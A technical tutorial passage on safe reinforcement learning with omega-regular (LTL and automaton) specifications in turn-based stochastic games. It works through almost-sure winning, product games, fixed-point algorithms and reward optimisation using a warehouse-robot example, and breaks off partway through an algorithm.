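# Safe reinforcement learning with omega-regular specifications when the environment's dynamics are unknown

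## Stochastic games, omega-regular specifications and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It picks an action, observes what happens, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet whatever the rewards are, and in the strictest versions it must meet them while it is still learning. In the version that draws on automata theory and the theory of infinite games, the agent knows neither the probabilities with which its actions succeed nor the rewards it will get, and part of the environment may work against it. The requirement concerns a run that never ends, for instance "never enter this room, and come back to that one again and again". The agent should meet it with probability one and, within that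 limit, collect as much reward as it can.

In one example, a warehouse robot must never enter the stairwell and must return to its dock infinitely often. Two routes lead from the corridor to the dock. The short route passes the top of the stairs and takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.99 and into the stairwell with probability 0.01. The wide route crosses an aisle where a pedestrian stands. If he steps aside, the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.5, and if he lingers, with probability 0.1. If the robot doesn't reach the dock on this route, it returns to the corridor. It also returns to the corridor after each visit to the dock, but it can never leave the stairwell. The robot earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the dock and no other rewards.

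The robot survives a single trip by the short route with probability 0.99. If it takes that route every time, it survives n trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero, so it eventually falls down the stairs with probability one.

### The game and its strategies

A Markov decision process is the standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are random. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a fixed probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. The robot would face one if the pedestrian acted with fixed probabilities. Suppose he steps aside with probability 0.7, independently each time. His behavior is then part of the transition probabilities, and the wide route reaches the dock with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

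Nobody knows the pedestrian's habits, though, and he may change them. A turn-based stochastic game assigns no probabilities to his choices. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a game as an extension of the Markov decision process in which an adversary picks the action in some states. The robot's game has four states. In the corridor, the robot picks the short route or the wide one. The wide route leads into the aisle, where the environment picks whether the pedestrian steps aside or lingers. The dock and the stairwell have a single action each. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) explains that many researchers count chance as half a player, so they call a Markov decision process a 1½-player game and a stochastic game with an opponent a 2½-player game.

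We model the pedestrian as an adversary, even if he isn't hostile, because a guarantee that holds against the worst pedestrian holds against every pedestrian. The drawback is that the robot must plan for someone who lingers forever, even if nobody in the building behaves that way.

A strategy is a rule that gives, for each finite history of the game, a probability distribution over the actions available at its end. It is memoryless if this distribution depends only on the current state, and it has finite memory if a finite machine can store everything the rule uses about the past. Bertrand and colleagues give about the smallest example in which memory matters. The game has one state with two loops, and the strategy must take each loop infinitely often. A memoryless strategy without randomness fails because it always picks the same loop. A strategy with two memory states can succeed by recording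 which loop it took last. A memoryless strategy that tosses a coin at every step to choose the loop also works, since it takes both loops infinitely often with probability one.

"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "on every run". In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger call a strategy sure winning if, whatever the opponent does, every possible run satisfies the requirement, and almost-sure winning if the requirement holds with probability one. In the coin example, an endless run of heads is possible but has probability zero, so the requirement is met almost surely but not surely. The same is true of the robot on the wide route. A lingering pedestrian can send it back to the corridor any number of times, but n failures in a row have probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the robot reaches the dock with probability one, and does so again after each departure.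 No strategy is sure winning, because the short route can end in the stairwell and an endless series of failures is possible on the wide one. When chance can make any finite number of attempts fail, almost-sure winning is about the strongest guarantee one can reasonably ask for.

The agent's winning region is the set of states from which it has an almost-surely winning strategy. Graph algorithms can compute this region when the game is known. For the robot, it consists of the corridor, the aisle and the dock.

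### Requirements on infinite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for such requirements. Each state carries labels, such as "dock" or "stairwell", and a formula combines labels with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to time. At a given moment, "always φ" holds if φ holds from then on, and "eventually φ" holds if φ holds then or at some later moment. Bozkurt and colleagues define both using the operator "until", with "eventually φ" short for "true until φ" and "always φ" short for "not eventually not φ".

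The order of the operators changes the meaning. "Always eventually dock" requires the robot to visit the dock infinitely often, while "eventually always dock" requires it to stay at the dock forever from some moment on. The rule for the warehouse robot is "always not stairwell, and always eventually dock".

In an example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot has the task "eventually always charging", meaning that from some point on it must charge forever. One route reliably reaches the charging station, but the adversary can then keep moving the robot to a workspace without a charger, so the probability of success is zero. The robot's best plan is therefore the other route, where it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1, and getting stuck there satisfies the task. If the task were only to charge infinitely often, the reliable route would succeed with probability one, because the robot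 can always return to the charger.

Omega-regular specifications are all the requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. They form a somewhat larger class than the requirements LTL can express. For example, "the lamp is on at every second step, and anything may happen in between" is omega-regular, but no LTL formula expresses it.

Most useful specifications mix safety with liveness. Every violation of a safety requirement shows at some finite moment, after which no continuation can repair it. A requirement is a liveness requirement if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proposed a formal definition of liveness in *Defining liveness* (1985) and showed that every requirement on runs is the intersection of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Manolios and Trefler (2003) restate their characterisation in topological terms,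 with safety requirements as closed sets of runs and liveness requirements as dense ones, where two runs are close if they agree on a long initial stretch.

The robot's rule has two parts. If the robot breaks the stairwell part in its first million steps, a log of those steps is enough to prove it, but no finite log can prove that the robot broke or kept the dock part, which is a liveness condition. A learner can therefore use experience to judge liveness only through a model of what the environment can and cannot do.

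### Automata that check a run

An automaton on infinite words reads the labels of a run one after another and changes its own state at each. Since the run has no last step, acceptance depends on which automaton states keep recurring. Write Inf for the set of states that the automaton visits infinitely often. The acceptance conditions then take the following form, which is that of Boker, Kupferman and Skrzypczak in *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017):

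- Büchi: some states are accepting, and Inf must contain at least one of them.
- Rabin: there is a list of pairs (E, F) of sets of states, and for at least one pair Inf must contain no state of E and at least one state of F.
- Parity: every state has a whole number, its priority, and the smallest priority in Inf must be even.

A Büchi condition is a parity condition in which accepting states have priority 0 and all others have priority 1. It is also a Rabin condition with one pair, whose set E is empty. For parity conditions, Bozkurt and colleagues require the largest recurring priority to be odd, while Bertrand and colleagues require it to be even. Renumbering the priorities converts one convention into another.

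An automaton with three states, waiting, docked and broken, can express the robot's rule. It starts in waiting. From either waiting or docked, the label "dock" moves it to docked, "stairwell" moves it to broken, and any other label moves it to waiting. It never leaves broken. Only docked is accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs that avoid the stairwell and reach the dock infinitely often. Finkbeiner's *Verification* gives an automaton of this kind for the general pattern "always b and infinitely often a". The robot's automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the next label determine the next state.

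Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular property, and "eventually always" is the standard counterexample. Finkbeiner states it for infinite words over the letters A and B in which only B occurs from some point on. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly these words. It accepts BBB…, so it visits an accepting state after some number of B's. If we insert an A at that point and continue with B's forever, the new word still has only finitely many A's, so the automaton accepts it too. Because the automaton is deterministic, it passes through the same states as before up to the insertion, and after some further B's it must visit an accepting state again. We can insert another A there and repeat the process forever. The resulting word has infinitely many A's, but the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often on it and so wrongly accepts it.

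A nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states, avoids this problem by jumping. It stays in a first state, at some point jumps to an accepting second state, and from then on can read only B. Such an automaton accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance, and jumping just after the last A does. A deterministic parity automaton doesn't need to jump. It enters a state of priority 1 whenever it reads A and a state of priority 2 whenever it reads B, so the smallest recurring priority is 2 exactly when the A's stop. Deterministic parity automata and deterministic Rabin automata can both express every omega-regular specification. A learning method that works only for deterministic Büchi automata therefore covers the warehouse robot, but not a robot that must eventually stay at its charger.

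### The product game

Each state of the product game pairs a state of the original game with a state of the automaton. Whenever the original game moves to a new state, the automaton reads that state's label and moves as well. The probabilities and which player chooses in each state carry over unchanged. The robot's product game has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, of which only four can occur.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state and its probability |
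|---|---|---|---|
| (corridor, waiting) | robot | short route | (dock, docked) 0.99; (stairwell, broken) 0.01 |
| (corridor, waiting) | robot | wide route | (aisle, waiting) 1 |
| (aisle, waiting) | pedestrian | step aside | (dock, docked) 0.5; (corridor, waiting) 0.5 |
| (aisle, waiting) | pedestrian | linger | (dock, docked) 0.1; (corridor, waiting) 0.9 |
| (dock, docked) | robot | drive out | (corridor, waiting) 1 |
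| (stairwell, broken) | robot | stay | (stairwell, broken) 1 |

The rule about whole runs is now a condition on states, that the run visits (dock, docked) infinitely often. Bozkurt and colleagues state more generally, for parity automata, that a run satisfies the formula if and only if the corresponding run of the product satisfies the parity condition, and that the probability of satisfying the formula equals the probability of satisfying the parity condition for every pair of strategies. A memoryless strategy in the product becomes a finite-memory strategy in the original game, with the automaton's state as its memory.

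In the robot's case the rule is so simple that the automaton's state follows from the robot's position, so the automaton adds no information. This is not true of another example from Bozkurt and colleagues, in which the agent succeeds if from some moment on it works without interruption and charges infinitely often, or if from some moment on it charges without interruption. At the charging station the adversary can either switch the agent off, which interrupts the work but not the charging, or push it into the workspace, which interrupts the charging but not the work. The agent wins if the adversary makes the same choice every time, but loses if the adversary alternates, because both interruptions then recur forever. Alternating requires memory in the original game, but a memoryless strategy is enough in the product game, where the adversary can choose each move based on the automaton's state.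 An agent that assumed a memoryless adversary in the original game would therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The construction needs a deterministic automaton, or something close to one. If the automaton is nondeterministic, someone has to make its choices during play, and the obvious candidate is the agent, who wants the automaton to accept. *Good-for-games ω-Pushdown Automata* (Lehtinen and Zimmermann, 2020) gives an example where this fails. The automaton accepts every infinite word over the letters a and b, so the agent cannot lose the original game. But an early choice commits the automaton to one of two branches, one accepting words with infinitely many a's and the other accepting words with finitely many. An opponent who controls the a's can wait for that choice and then produce a word that the chosen branch rejects, so the agent loses the product game.

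According to Boker and colleagues, the difficulty is that each guess "should accommodate all possible futures". Every complete word has a right choice, but in a game the choice must be made before the word is complete. Chance can cause the same problem without an opponent. If a coin toss after the guess decides whether the a's will stop, the agent guesses right only half the time.

Some nondeterministic automata can be used, including those that are good for games. An automaton is good for games if a rule can make all its choices from only the labels read so far and still accept every word the automaton accepts. Boker and colleagues report that these automata express no more than deterministic ones with the same type of acceptance condition, but can be exponentially smaller. Translating LTL formulas into them can still cause doubly exponential growth in size, as it can for deterministic automata.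 For Markov decision processes, which have no opponent, several learning methods use limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These automata make no more choices once they enter their accepting part.

### End components

An end component of a Markov decision process is a set of states, together with at least one action for each state, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from every state in the set to every other. A classical result is that, whatever strategy the agent follows, the states it visits infinitely often and the actions it uses there infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Whether a run satisfies a Büchi, Rabin or parity condition therefore depends only on the end component in which it settles.

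If the pedestrian lingers every time, the product game becomes a Markov decision process with two end components. One contains the corridor, the aisle and the dock, includes the accepting state, and allows only the wide route in the corridor. The other is the stairwell. The short route belongs to neither because it can lead to the stairwell, and no action leads back from there.

Both components depend only on the transition graph, meaning which next states are possible after each action. They would not change if the risk of a fall were 0.3 instead of 0.01, or if the lingering pedestrian let the robot through once in a thousand attempts instead of once in ten. But if the risk of a fall were exactly zero, the first component would also include the short route.

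If both players fix memoryless strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain, and the counterpart of an end component is a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that the run cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. Bozkurt and colleagues use these components to obtain the probability of satisfying a specification, which equals the probability of reaching a component whose recurring states meet the acceptance condition.

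### Rewards and what a learner can promise

The discounted reward of a run with step rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Wen and Topcu (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward*, define a strategy's value at a state as the expected discounted reward from that state when the environment acts to minimize it. A strategy is ε-optimal over a set of strategies if, from every state, its value is within ε of the best value that strategies in the set can reach.

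In the robot example, the optimal strategy depends on which strategies are allowed. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the corridor, always taking the short route is optimal among all strategies, with a value of about 5.0. The wide route has a value of about 0.45 if the pedestrian always lingers and about 1.95 if the pedestrian always steps aside. Almost-surely winning strategies can never use the short route, so the best value among them is about 0.45.

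Mean payoff is the long-run average reward per step. The averages along a run may not converge, so Bertrand and colleagues define two versions, using the lower and upper limits, and remark that the two are equivalent in most settings. Rewards in any finite initial part of a run do not affect the mean payoff. The short route has a mean payoff of zero because the robot ends up in the stairwell and stays there. The wide route against a lingering pedestrian takes an average of 21 steps per arrival (ten two-step attempts and one step out of the dock), so its mean payoff is 1/21, or about 0.048.

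So the two measures rank the routes in opposite order. The fall on the short route comes after about 200 steps on average, and at γ = 0.9 a reward that far ahead counts for less than a billionth of an immediate one.

All these values depend on the true probabilities, but a learner has only samples. The usual guarantee is therefore "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns a strategy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ. The number of samples it needs has a bound known in advance, typically a polynomial in the size of the game, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ).

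The δ allows for the case in which the samples mislead the learner. If many robots each tried the short route up to a hundred times, more than a third (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) would never fall, and their data would contain no record of the stairwell. Such a robot would compute, correctly for its own model, that the short route satisfies the specification with probability one. Almost-sure winning means that a fixed strategy wins with probability one over its future runs in the true game, whereas 1−δ is a probability over the samples from which the learner built the strategy.

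## Winning with probability one against an adversary

A strategy can give a stronger or weaker guarantee that a requirement will be met. Suppose for now that both players know the whole game, including its probabilities. The agent fixes a strategy, and the opponent may then choose the reply that is worst for the agent.

### Four senses of winning

Besides sure winning (on every possible run) and almost-sure winning (with probability one), Chatterjee and Henzinger consider two weaker senses. From a given state, the agent can also win

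- limit-surely, if for every number r below 1 some strategy satisfies the requirement with probability at least r, whatever the opponent does (the strategy may differ from one r to the next);
- with probability at least p, if one strategy satisfies it with probability at least p, whatever the opponent does.

The value of a state is the least upper bound of the probabilities that the agent can guarantee from there.

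On the wide route, the warehouse robot wins the safety half of its rule surely, but the dock half only almost surely. If someone closes the aisle and leaves only the short route, the robot's best chance of reaching the dock once is 0.99. The value of its full rule drops to zero, because repeated trips almost surely end in the stairwell eventually.

For a safety requirement, winning almost surely is the same as winning surely. Any violation occurs within finitely many steps, and if those steps are possible, their probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. A robot that wins its whole rule almost surely therefore doesn't enter the stairwell on any possible run, though it may still fail the liveness half of the rule on a set of runs with probability zero.

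To separate limit-sure from almost-sure winning, Chatterjee and Henzinger use a concurrent game, in which both players choose their actions simultaneously. We can picture the players as the robot and the pedestrian on opposite sides of a doorway. In each round the robot waits or drives, and the pedestrian stays put or walks through. If exactly one of them moves, the robot gets past and wins. If both move, they collide and the robot loses. If neither moves, they play another round. Suppose the robot drives with probability 0.01 in every round. If the pedestrian walks through in some round, they collide in that round with probability 0.01. If he stays put forever, the robot eventually drives through with probability 1. The robot therefore wins with probability at least 0.99. It can get as close to 1 as it likes by driving with a smaller positive probability, but it can't reach 1. If it never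 drives, the pedestrian can stay put forever, and the robot never wins. Otherwise, he can walk through in the first round in which it might drive, and they collide with positive probability.

Turn-based games have no such gap. Chatterjee and Henzinger report that in finite turn-based games with parity or Rabin conditions, the agent has an optimal strategy that is memoryless and deterministic. If the value is 1, this strategy wins almost surely. From any state outside the winning region, the opponent can therefore keep the agent's probability of success below a fixed number less than 1.

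An agent may need to satisfy one requirement surely and another almost surely. The robot's rule has this form, and one memoryless strategy satisfies both parts. A memoryless strategy isn't always enough, though. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2019) shows this with an example from earlier work by Berthon and colleagues. The agent tosses a coin that takes it to a state l with probability one half. After a failed toss, it may toss again or give up and go to a state r. Every run must visit l or r infinitely often, and with probability one the run must visit r only finitely often. The agent succeeds if it allows itself n tosses in round n before giving up. It then gives up in round n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and since these probabilities have a finite sum, it gives up only finitely often with probability one. Keeping track of the growing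 number of tosses takes unlimited memory, and Chatterjee and Piterman prove that no finite memory is enough.

### Computing the winning region

Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness*, give an algorithm for requirements of the form "stay inside a safe set Q and visit a goal set G infinitely often". They write it as a nested fixed point:

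νY. μX. Q ∩ [(G ∩ Cpre(Y)) ∪ Apre(Y, X)]

Cpre(Y) contains the states from which the agent can make certain that the next state is in Y. Apre(Y, X) contains the states from which it can make certain that the next state is in Y and also give it a positive probability of being in X. Where the agent moves, a single action must do both, and where the environment moves, every action must. The symbol ν stands for a greatest fixed point, which the algorithm finds by starting with all states and removing some. The symbol μ stands for a least fixed point, which it finds by starting with no states and adding some. As a procedure, the formula has three steps:

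1. Let Y be the set of all states.
2. Start with X empty. Add every safe state that either is a goal state in Cpre(Y) or belongs to Apre(Y, X). Repeat until X stops growing.
3. If X differs from Y, replace Y by X and go back to step 2. Otherwise Y is the winning region.

On the robot's game, the algorithm takes two passes.

| Pass | Y at the start | States added to X, in order | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
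| 1 | corridor, aisle, dock, stairwell | dock; then corridor and aisle | acceptable, because Y still contains the stairwell |
| 2 | corridor, aisle, dock | dock; then aisle; then corridor | ruled out, because it can lead out of Y |

In the second pass, the dock enters X first because its only action leads to the corridor, which is in Y. The aisle enters next because each of the pedestrian's actions there reaches the dock with positive probability and otherwise returns to the corridor. The corridor enters last because the robot can take the wide route. X now equals Y, so the algorithm stops with these three states as the winning region. To win, the robot picks in each state the action that brought that state into X in the final pass.

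If we replace Apre(Y, X) with Cpre(X), the formula treats chance as a second opponent and computes the states from which the agent wins surely. The dock still enters X, but the aisle doesn't, because an attempt can fail and lead back to the corridor, which isn't in X. The first pass ends with the dock alone, and the second removes the dock too, because its only action leads to the corridor. So the robot can't win surely from any state, although it wins almost surely from three.

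Larger games can need more passes, because removing one state can force the algorithm to remove others. In a nine-state example from Banerjee and colleagues, state 1 is unsafe, and the opponent can move from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2. The algorithm drops these three states in three successive passes. It also drops state 9, a goal state with no way out, and state 7, from which the opponent can send the run to 9. These last two states would be acceptable if the agent only had to reach the goal once.

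The algorithm requires only a positive probability of progress, which is enough because the game is finite. From each state of the region, the agent's action keeps the run inside the region and, with positive probability, moves it to a state that entered X earlier. If the region has n states, the run therefore visits the goal within n steps with probability at least some ε > 0. The probability that it misses the goal in k successive stretches of n steps is at most (1−ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. The same holds after every visit, so with probability one the run visits the goal infinitely often. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) takes the same step for Büchi conditions, using the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result about which events recur infinitely often. For the robot in the corridor, a stretch of two steps is enough, with ε = 0.1.

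Conversely, the agent can't win almost surely from any state that the algorithm removes. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) proves this for a closely related formula by induction on the algorithm's passes. Suppose that the claim holds for all states removed so far, and that another safe state now stays outside X. Then, whatever the agent does, the opponent can play so that the run either never visits the goal again or has a positive probability of becoming unsafe or leaving Y. Once the run leaves Y, the agent loses with positive probability.

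### The cost for Büchi, parity and Rabin conditions

Banerjee and colleagues count symbolic steps, which are operations on sets of states rather than single states. The table combines their bounds with the complexity classes that Chatterjee and Henzinger report. Here n is the number of states of the product game.

| Condition | Markov decision process | Turn-based stochastic game | Symbolic steps in the game |
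|---|---|---|---|
| safety and Büchi | polynomial time | polynomial time | O(n²) |
| parity, 2k priorities | polynomial time | in NP ∩ co-NP | O(nᵏ⁺¹) |
| Rabin, k pairs | polynomial time | NP-complete | O(nᵏ⁺² k!) |

A problem is in NP if a short certificate can prove a "yes" answer, and in co-NP if one can prove a "no" answer. For a Rabin condition, a memoryless strategy for the agent can certify "yes". Once we fix this strategy, only the opponent has choices, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Markov decision processes can check whether the opponent can stop the agent from winning with probability one. For a parity condition, the opponent's aim is also a parity condition, so a memoryless strategy for the opponent can certify "no". This argument does not extend to Rabin conditions, because the opponent may need memory. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a major open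 problem, according to Chatterjee and Piterman.

For the case without an opponent, *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, 2011) lowered the bound from O(n²) to O(n√m) symbolic steps, where m is the number of edges. For parity conditions with many priorities, *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* gives a bound whose exponent grows only logarithmically with the number of priorities.

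The earlier way to solve stochastic Rabin games replaced each chance state with a small game between the two players. By Banerjee and colleagues' bounds, their direct method saves a factor of (k+1)ᵏ⁺³, or 4,096 for three pairs. The factorial k! is harder to remove. Di Stasio and Vardi (2026), in *Rabin Games Revisited*, cite a lower bound for Rabin games without chance. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a widely held conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability is, no algorithm polynomial in n can do much better than k!. They recover a recursive algorithm from Rabin's 1972 proof and show that storing intermediate results eliminates the factorial, but the running time may then grow exponentially with the number of states.

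Solving games with Büchi-like conditions scales well in practice. Banerjee and colleagues used their tool to find a strategy that keeps a network protocol from deadlocking. On a 48-core machine, the tool solved an instance with 5.3 million states in about 7 seconds and one with 87 million in about 200 seconds.

### Why only the transition graph matters

The algorithm never uses a probability, only whether it is zero. The same is true of almost-sure winning for every omega-regular specification, and the argument has four steps:

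1. The product game is finite and turn-based, so if the agent can win almost surely, it can do so with a memoryless strategy that uses no randomness. There are finitely many of these to examine.
2. Fix one of them. The opponent now faces a Markov decision process with fixed probabilities, in which the run settles in an end component with probability one.
3. The transition graph determines the end components and whether the opponent can reach them. If a path to one exists, the opponent can follow it with positive probability, and once there it can stay and visit every state of the component infinitely often with probability one.
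4. The strategy therefore wins almost surely if and only if every end component that the opponent can reach satisfies the acceptance condition.

If the robot always takes the wide route, every reachable end component contains the dock, whether the pedestrian steps aside, lingers or mixes the two. If the robot takes the short route, the stairwell is reachable.

Banerjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion another way. They let the opponent choose the outcome of each chance move, but require it to pick every possible outcome infinitely often if the run keeps returning to that move. This fairness constraint restricts the opponent less than real chance would, since it may pick the outcomes in any order, such as a fixed rotation. The agent nevertheless wins this game from exactly the states from which it wins the original almost surely. Fairness is therefore the only property of chance that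 the agent needs to win with probability one.

### When a premise fails

The first premise is that the game is finite. Suppose the robot must clear a backlog of parcels infinitely often, and at each step the backlog shrinks by one with probability q or grows by one with probability 1−q. An empty backlog always grows to one parcel. With no limit on the backlog, the game has infinitely many states. If q is at least 0.5, the robot clears the backlog infinitely often with probability one. If q = 0.4, it clears a backlog of one parcel with probability only 2/3, and with probability one the backlog eventually grows without ever emptying again. The transition graph is the same for q = 0.5 and q = 0.4. *Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* (2012) shows that a fixed-point characterization still holds for countably many states if the opponent always has finitely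 many choices and the game has a finite attractor, which is a finite set of states that the run reaches with probability one whatever the players do. The backlog game has a finite attractor for q = 0.5 but not for q = 0.4, so whether this condition holds depends on the transition probabilities.

The second premise is that the graph is correct. If it lacks the edge from the short route to the stairwell, the algorithm keeps the short route, and a robot that relies on it eventually falls. An edge that doesn't exist in reality can also do harm. Suppose the graph shows a lingering pedestrian sometimes letting the robot through, when in fact he never does. The robot then keeps trying forever and stays out of the stairwell, but it may never reach the dock again. The true winning region would be empty, because the corridor and the aisle would form an end component without the dock. Extra edges can't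 endanger the safety part of a rule, since they only give the agent more to avoid, but they can make a liveness requirement look achievable when it isn't. How an agent could learn the graph is a separate problem.

The probabilities must also stay fixed, or at least not shrink too fast. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down and its nth attempt on the wide route succeeds with probability 1/(n+1)². Every attempt can still succeed, so the graph hasn't changed. But with probability one half the robot never reaches the dock, and with probability one it gets there only finitely often, because the success probabilities have a finite sum. If they fell only as 1/(n+1), the sum would be infinite and the robot would keep arriving. A positive lower bound on the probabilities of all possible transitions restores the guarantee, even if the opponent can change the probabilities at every step.

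In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the closest earlier work on temporal logic assumed constant support, meaning that every choice in the set makes the same next states possible. If the set also includes its limits, the probabilities of those next states have a positive lower bound, and the winning region depends only on the graph. Without constant support, the graph is not enough to determine the winning region, because the adversary can make an outcome impossible. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide almost-sure reachability and parity without restricting the structure of the process, but they need an oracle that answers questions about the uncertainty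 sets.

The last premise is that the players take turns. Suppose instead that the robot and the pedestrian meet face to face in a narrow passage and both sidestep at the same moment. If the robot follows a fixed rule, a pedestrian who knows the rule can block it forever. If it tosses a coin, it gets past with probability one half in each round, and so almost surely gets past eventually. This example, also adapted from Chatterjee and Henzinger, breaks the first step of the argument, which relied on strategies without randomness. For Büchi conditions the probabilities still don't matter, because a nested fixed point of the same shape computes the winning region, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. For parity conditions, however, Chatterjee and Henzinger report that winning almost surely can require infinite memory.

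A turn-based model of simultaneous moves can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the pedestrian moves second in the narrow passage, knowing what the robot did, the robot has no winning strategy in the model even though it has one when both move at once. If he moves first at the doorway, the model is too optimistic, because the robot can see his move and do the opposite.

### No deadline

If the chance of getting past a lingering pedestrian falls from one in ten to one in a million, the winning region stays the same, but the robot waits longer on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the robot needs 1/q attempts on average.

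| Chance per attempt | Average number of attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (he steps aside) | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 (he lingers) | 10 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

The robot wins almost surely in every row of the table, using the same strategy each time. The average grows without bound as q approaches zero, and when q is zero the robot can no longer win.

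The wait can be very long even when no single probability is small. Suppose that ten doors stand between the corridor and the dock, that each opens with probability one half, and that every failure sends the robot back to the first door. The robot then needs 2,046 attempts on average to reach the dock. With thirty doors the average exceeds two billion, although the robot still wins almost surely. A strategy that also pursues reward can lengthen the wait further without losing this guarantee.

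Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, study a stricter kind of liveness, which requires satisfaction within some bounded time, although the bound need not be known in advance. The robot cannot meet this requirement if the pedestrian always lingers. A hundred attempts in a row then fail with probability of about 0.00003, but the robot makes infinitely many trips, so with probability one this happens infinitely often. The same is true of any finite number of failures in a row, so no bound holds.

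When a requirement has a fixed deadline, its value depends on the transition probabilities as well as the transition graph. If the pedestrian can linger, "reach the dock within 20 attempts" has a value of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If lingering cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.001, the value would be about 0.02, even though the graph would be the same.

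## Discounted reward among strategies that win almost surely

An agent that only has to win almost surely often has many strategies to choose from. Suppose the warehouse gets a ramp that takes the robot from the corridor to the dock with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns it to the corridor, whatever the pedestrian does. The robot wins with probability one on either the ramp or the wide route, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer one. But with γ = 0.9, the ramp has a value of about 2.36 and the wide route about 0.45, because a lingering pedestrian can delay the robot on the wide route.

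Wen and Topcu use discounted reward to choose among strategies that win almost surely. They assume that the agent knows the whole game, including its probabilities and rewards, and that the requirement is a Rabin condition. The agent seeks the highest value among the almost-surely winning strategies, where a strategy's value is its discounted reward against the opponent who lowers that reward the most. This opponent may not be the one who most endangers the requirement.

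### What the requirement costs

In one of Wen and Topcu's examples, the agent has to visit a goal state infinitely often. From the initial state, it can also move to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every step but can never reach the goal. No other move earns any reward. Without the requirement, the best strategy is to move to that state and stay there, which gives a discounted reward of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), or 9 at γ = 0.9. Every winning strategy avoids that state and earns 0.

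Wen and Topcu prove that this gap cannot arise if the agent can win almost surely from every state. In that case, the best value over winning strategies equals the best value over all strategies, where "best value" means the supremum, which no single strategy need reach.

The proof combines two memoryless strategies, both of which exist in a finite turn-based game. One wins almost surely from every state, and the other earns the highest possible discounted reward. The agent follows the high-earning strategy for C steps and then switches permanently to the winning one. It still wins almost surely, because the first C steps don't affect whether a Rabin condition holds. If no single reward exceeds R_max, the total discounted reward after step C is at most γᶜR_max/(1−γ). This bound tends to zero as C grows, so a large enough C brings the agent's discounted reward arbitrarily close to the best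 value.

Most games have states outside the winning region, but a winning strategy never takes an action that could lead to one. We can therefore delete those states and actions and apply the result to the game that remains. The requirement lowers the achievable reward only by ruling out the deleted actions. In the robot's original game without the ramp, the only deleted action is the short route, which accounts for the whole drop from about 5.0 to about 0.45. Inside the region, having to return somewhere infinitely often doesn't lower the supremum further, because the agent can delay each return arbitrarily long.

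### An optimum that no strategy reaches

Another of Wen and Topcu's games has two states, q₀ and q₁, and the agent must visit q₀ infinitely often. In q₀ the agent has no choice and earns nothing. At each step it moves to q₁ with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays. In q₁ it can stay for a reward of 1 or return to q₀ for no reward. It can win from both states, for example by always returning to q₀ at once.

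Let γ = 0.9. An agent that stays in q₁ forever earns 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so the supremum over winning strategies is also 10. To earn 10, the agent must collect a reward at every step with probability one, so it can never return to q₀. Every winning strategy returns to q₀ with probability one and therefore earns less than 10.

If the agent stays for n steps and then returns, its value from q₁ is at most about 10 − 9.92 × 0.9ⁿ. The factor is 9.92 rather than 10 because the agent may come back to q₁ later. The best value from q₀ is about 0.089. This bound is 6.54 for 10 steps, 8.79 for 20 and 9.95 for 50. For every winning strategy, there is a better one that stays longer.

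A pure safety requirement never causes this problem. Once we delete the actions that can leave the winning region, every remaining strategy wins, including the memoryless one with the highest value. The problem comes from liveness requirements, because a strategy can delay progress for any finite time and still win, but not forever.

Wen and Topcu give an algorithm that decides whether some winning strategy reaches the supremum:

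1. Compute the winning region and delete the actions that can lead out of it.
2. Compute the best value V*(s) of every remaining state s. In the agent's states, V*(s) is the maximum over actions of the expected reward plus γ times V* of the next state. In the opponent's states, it is the minimum.
3. In each of the agent's states, keep only the optimal actions, which are those that attain the maximum.
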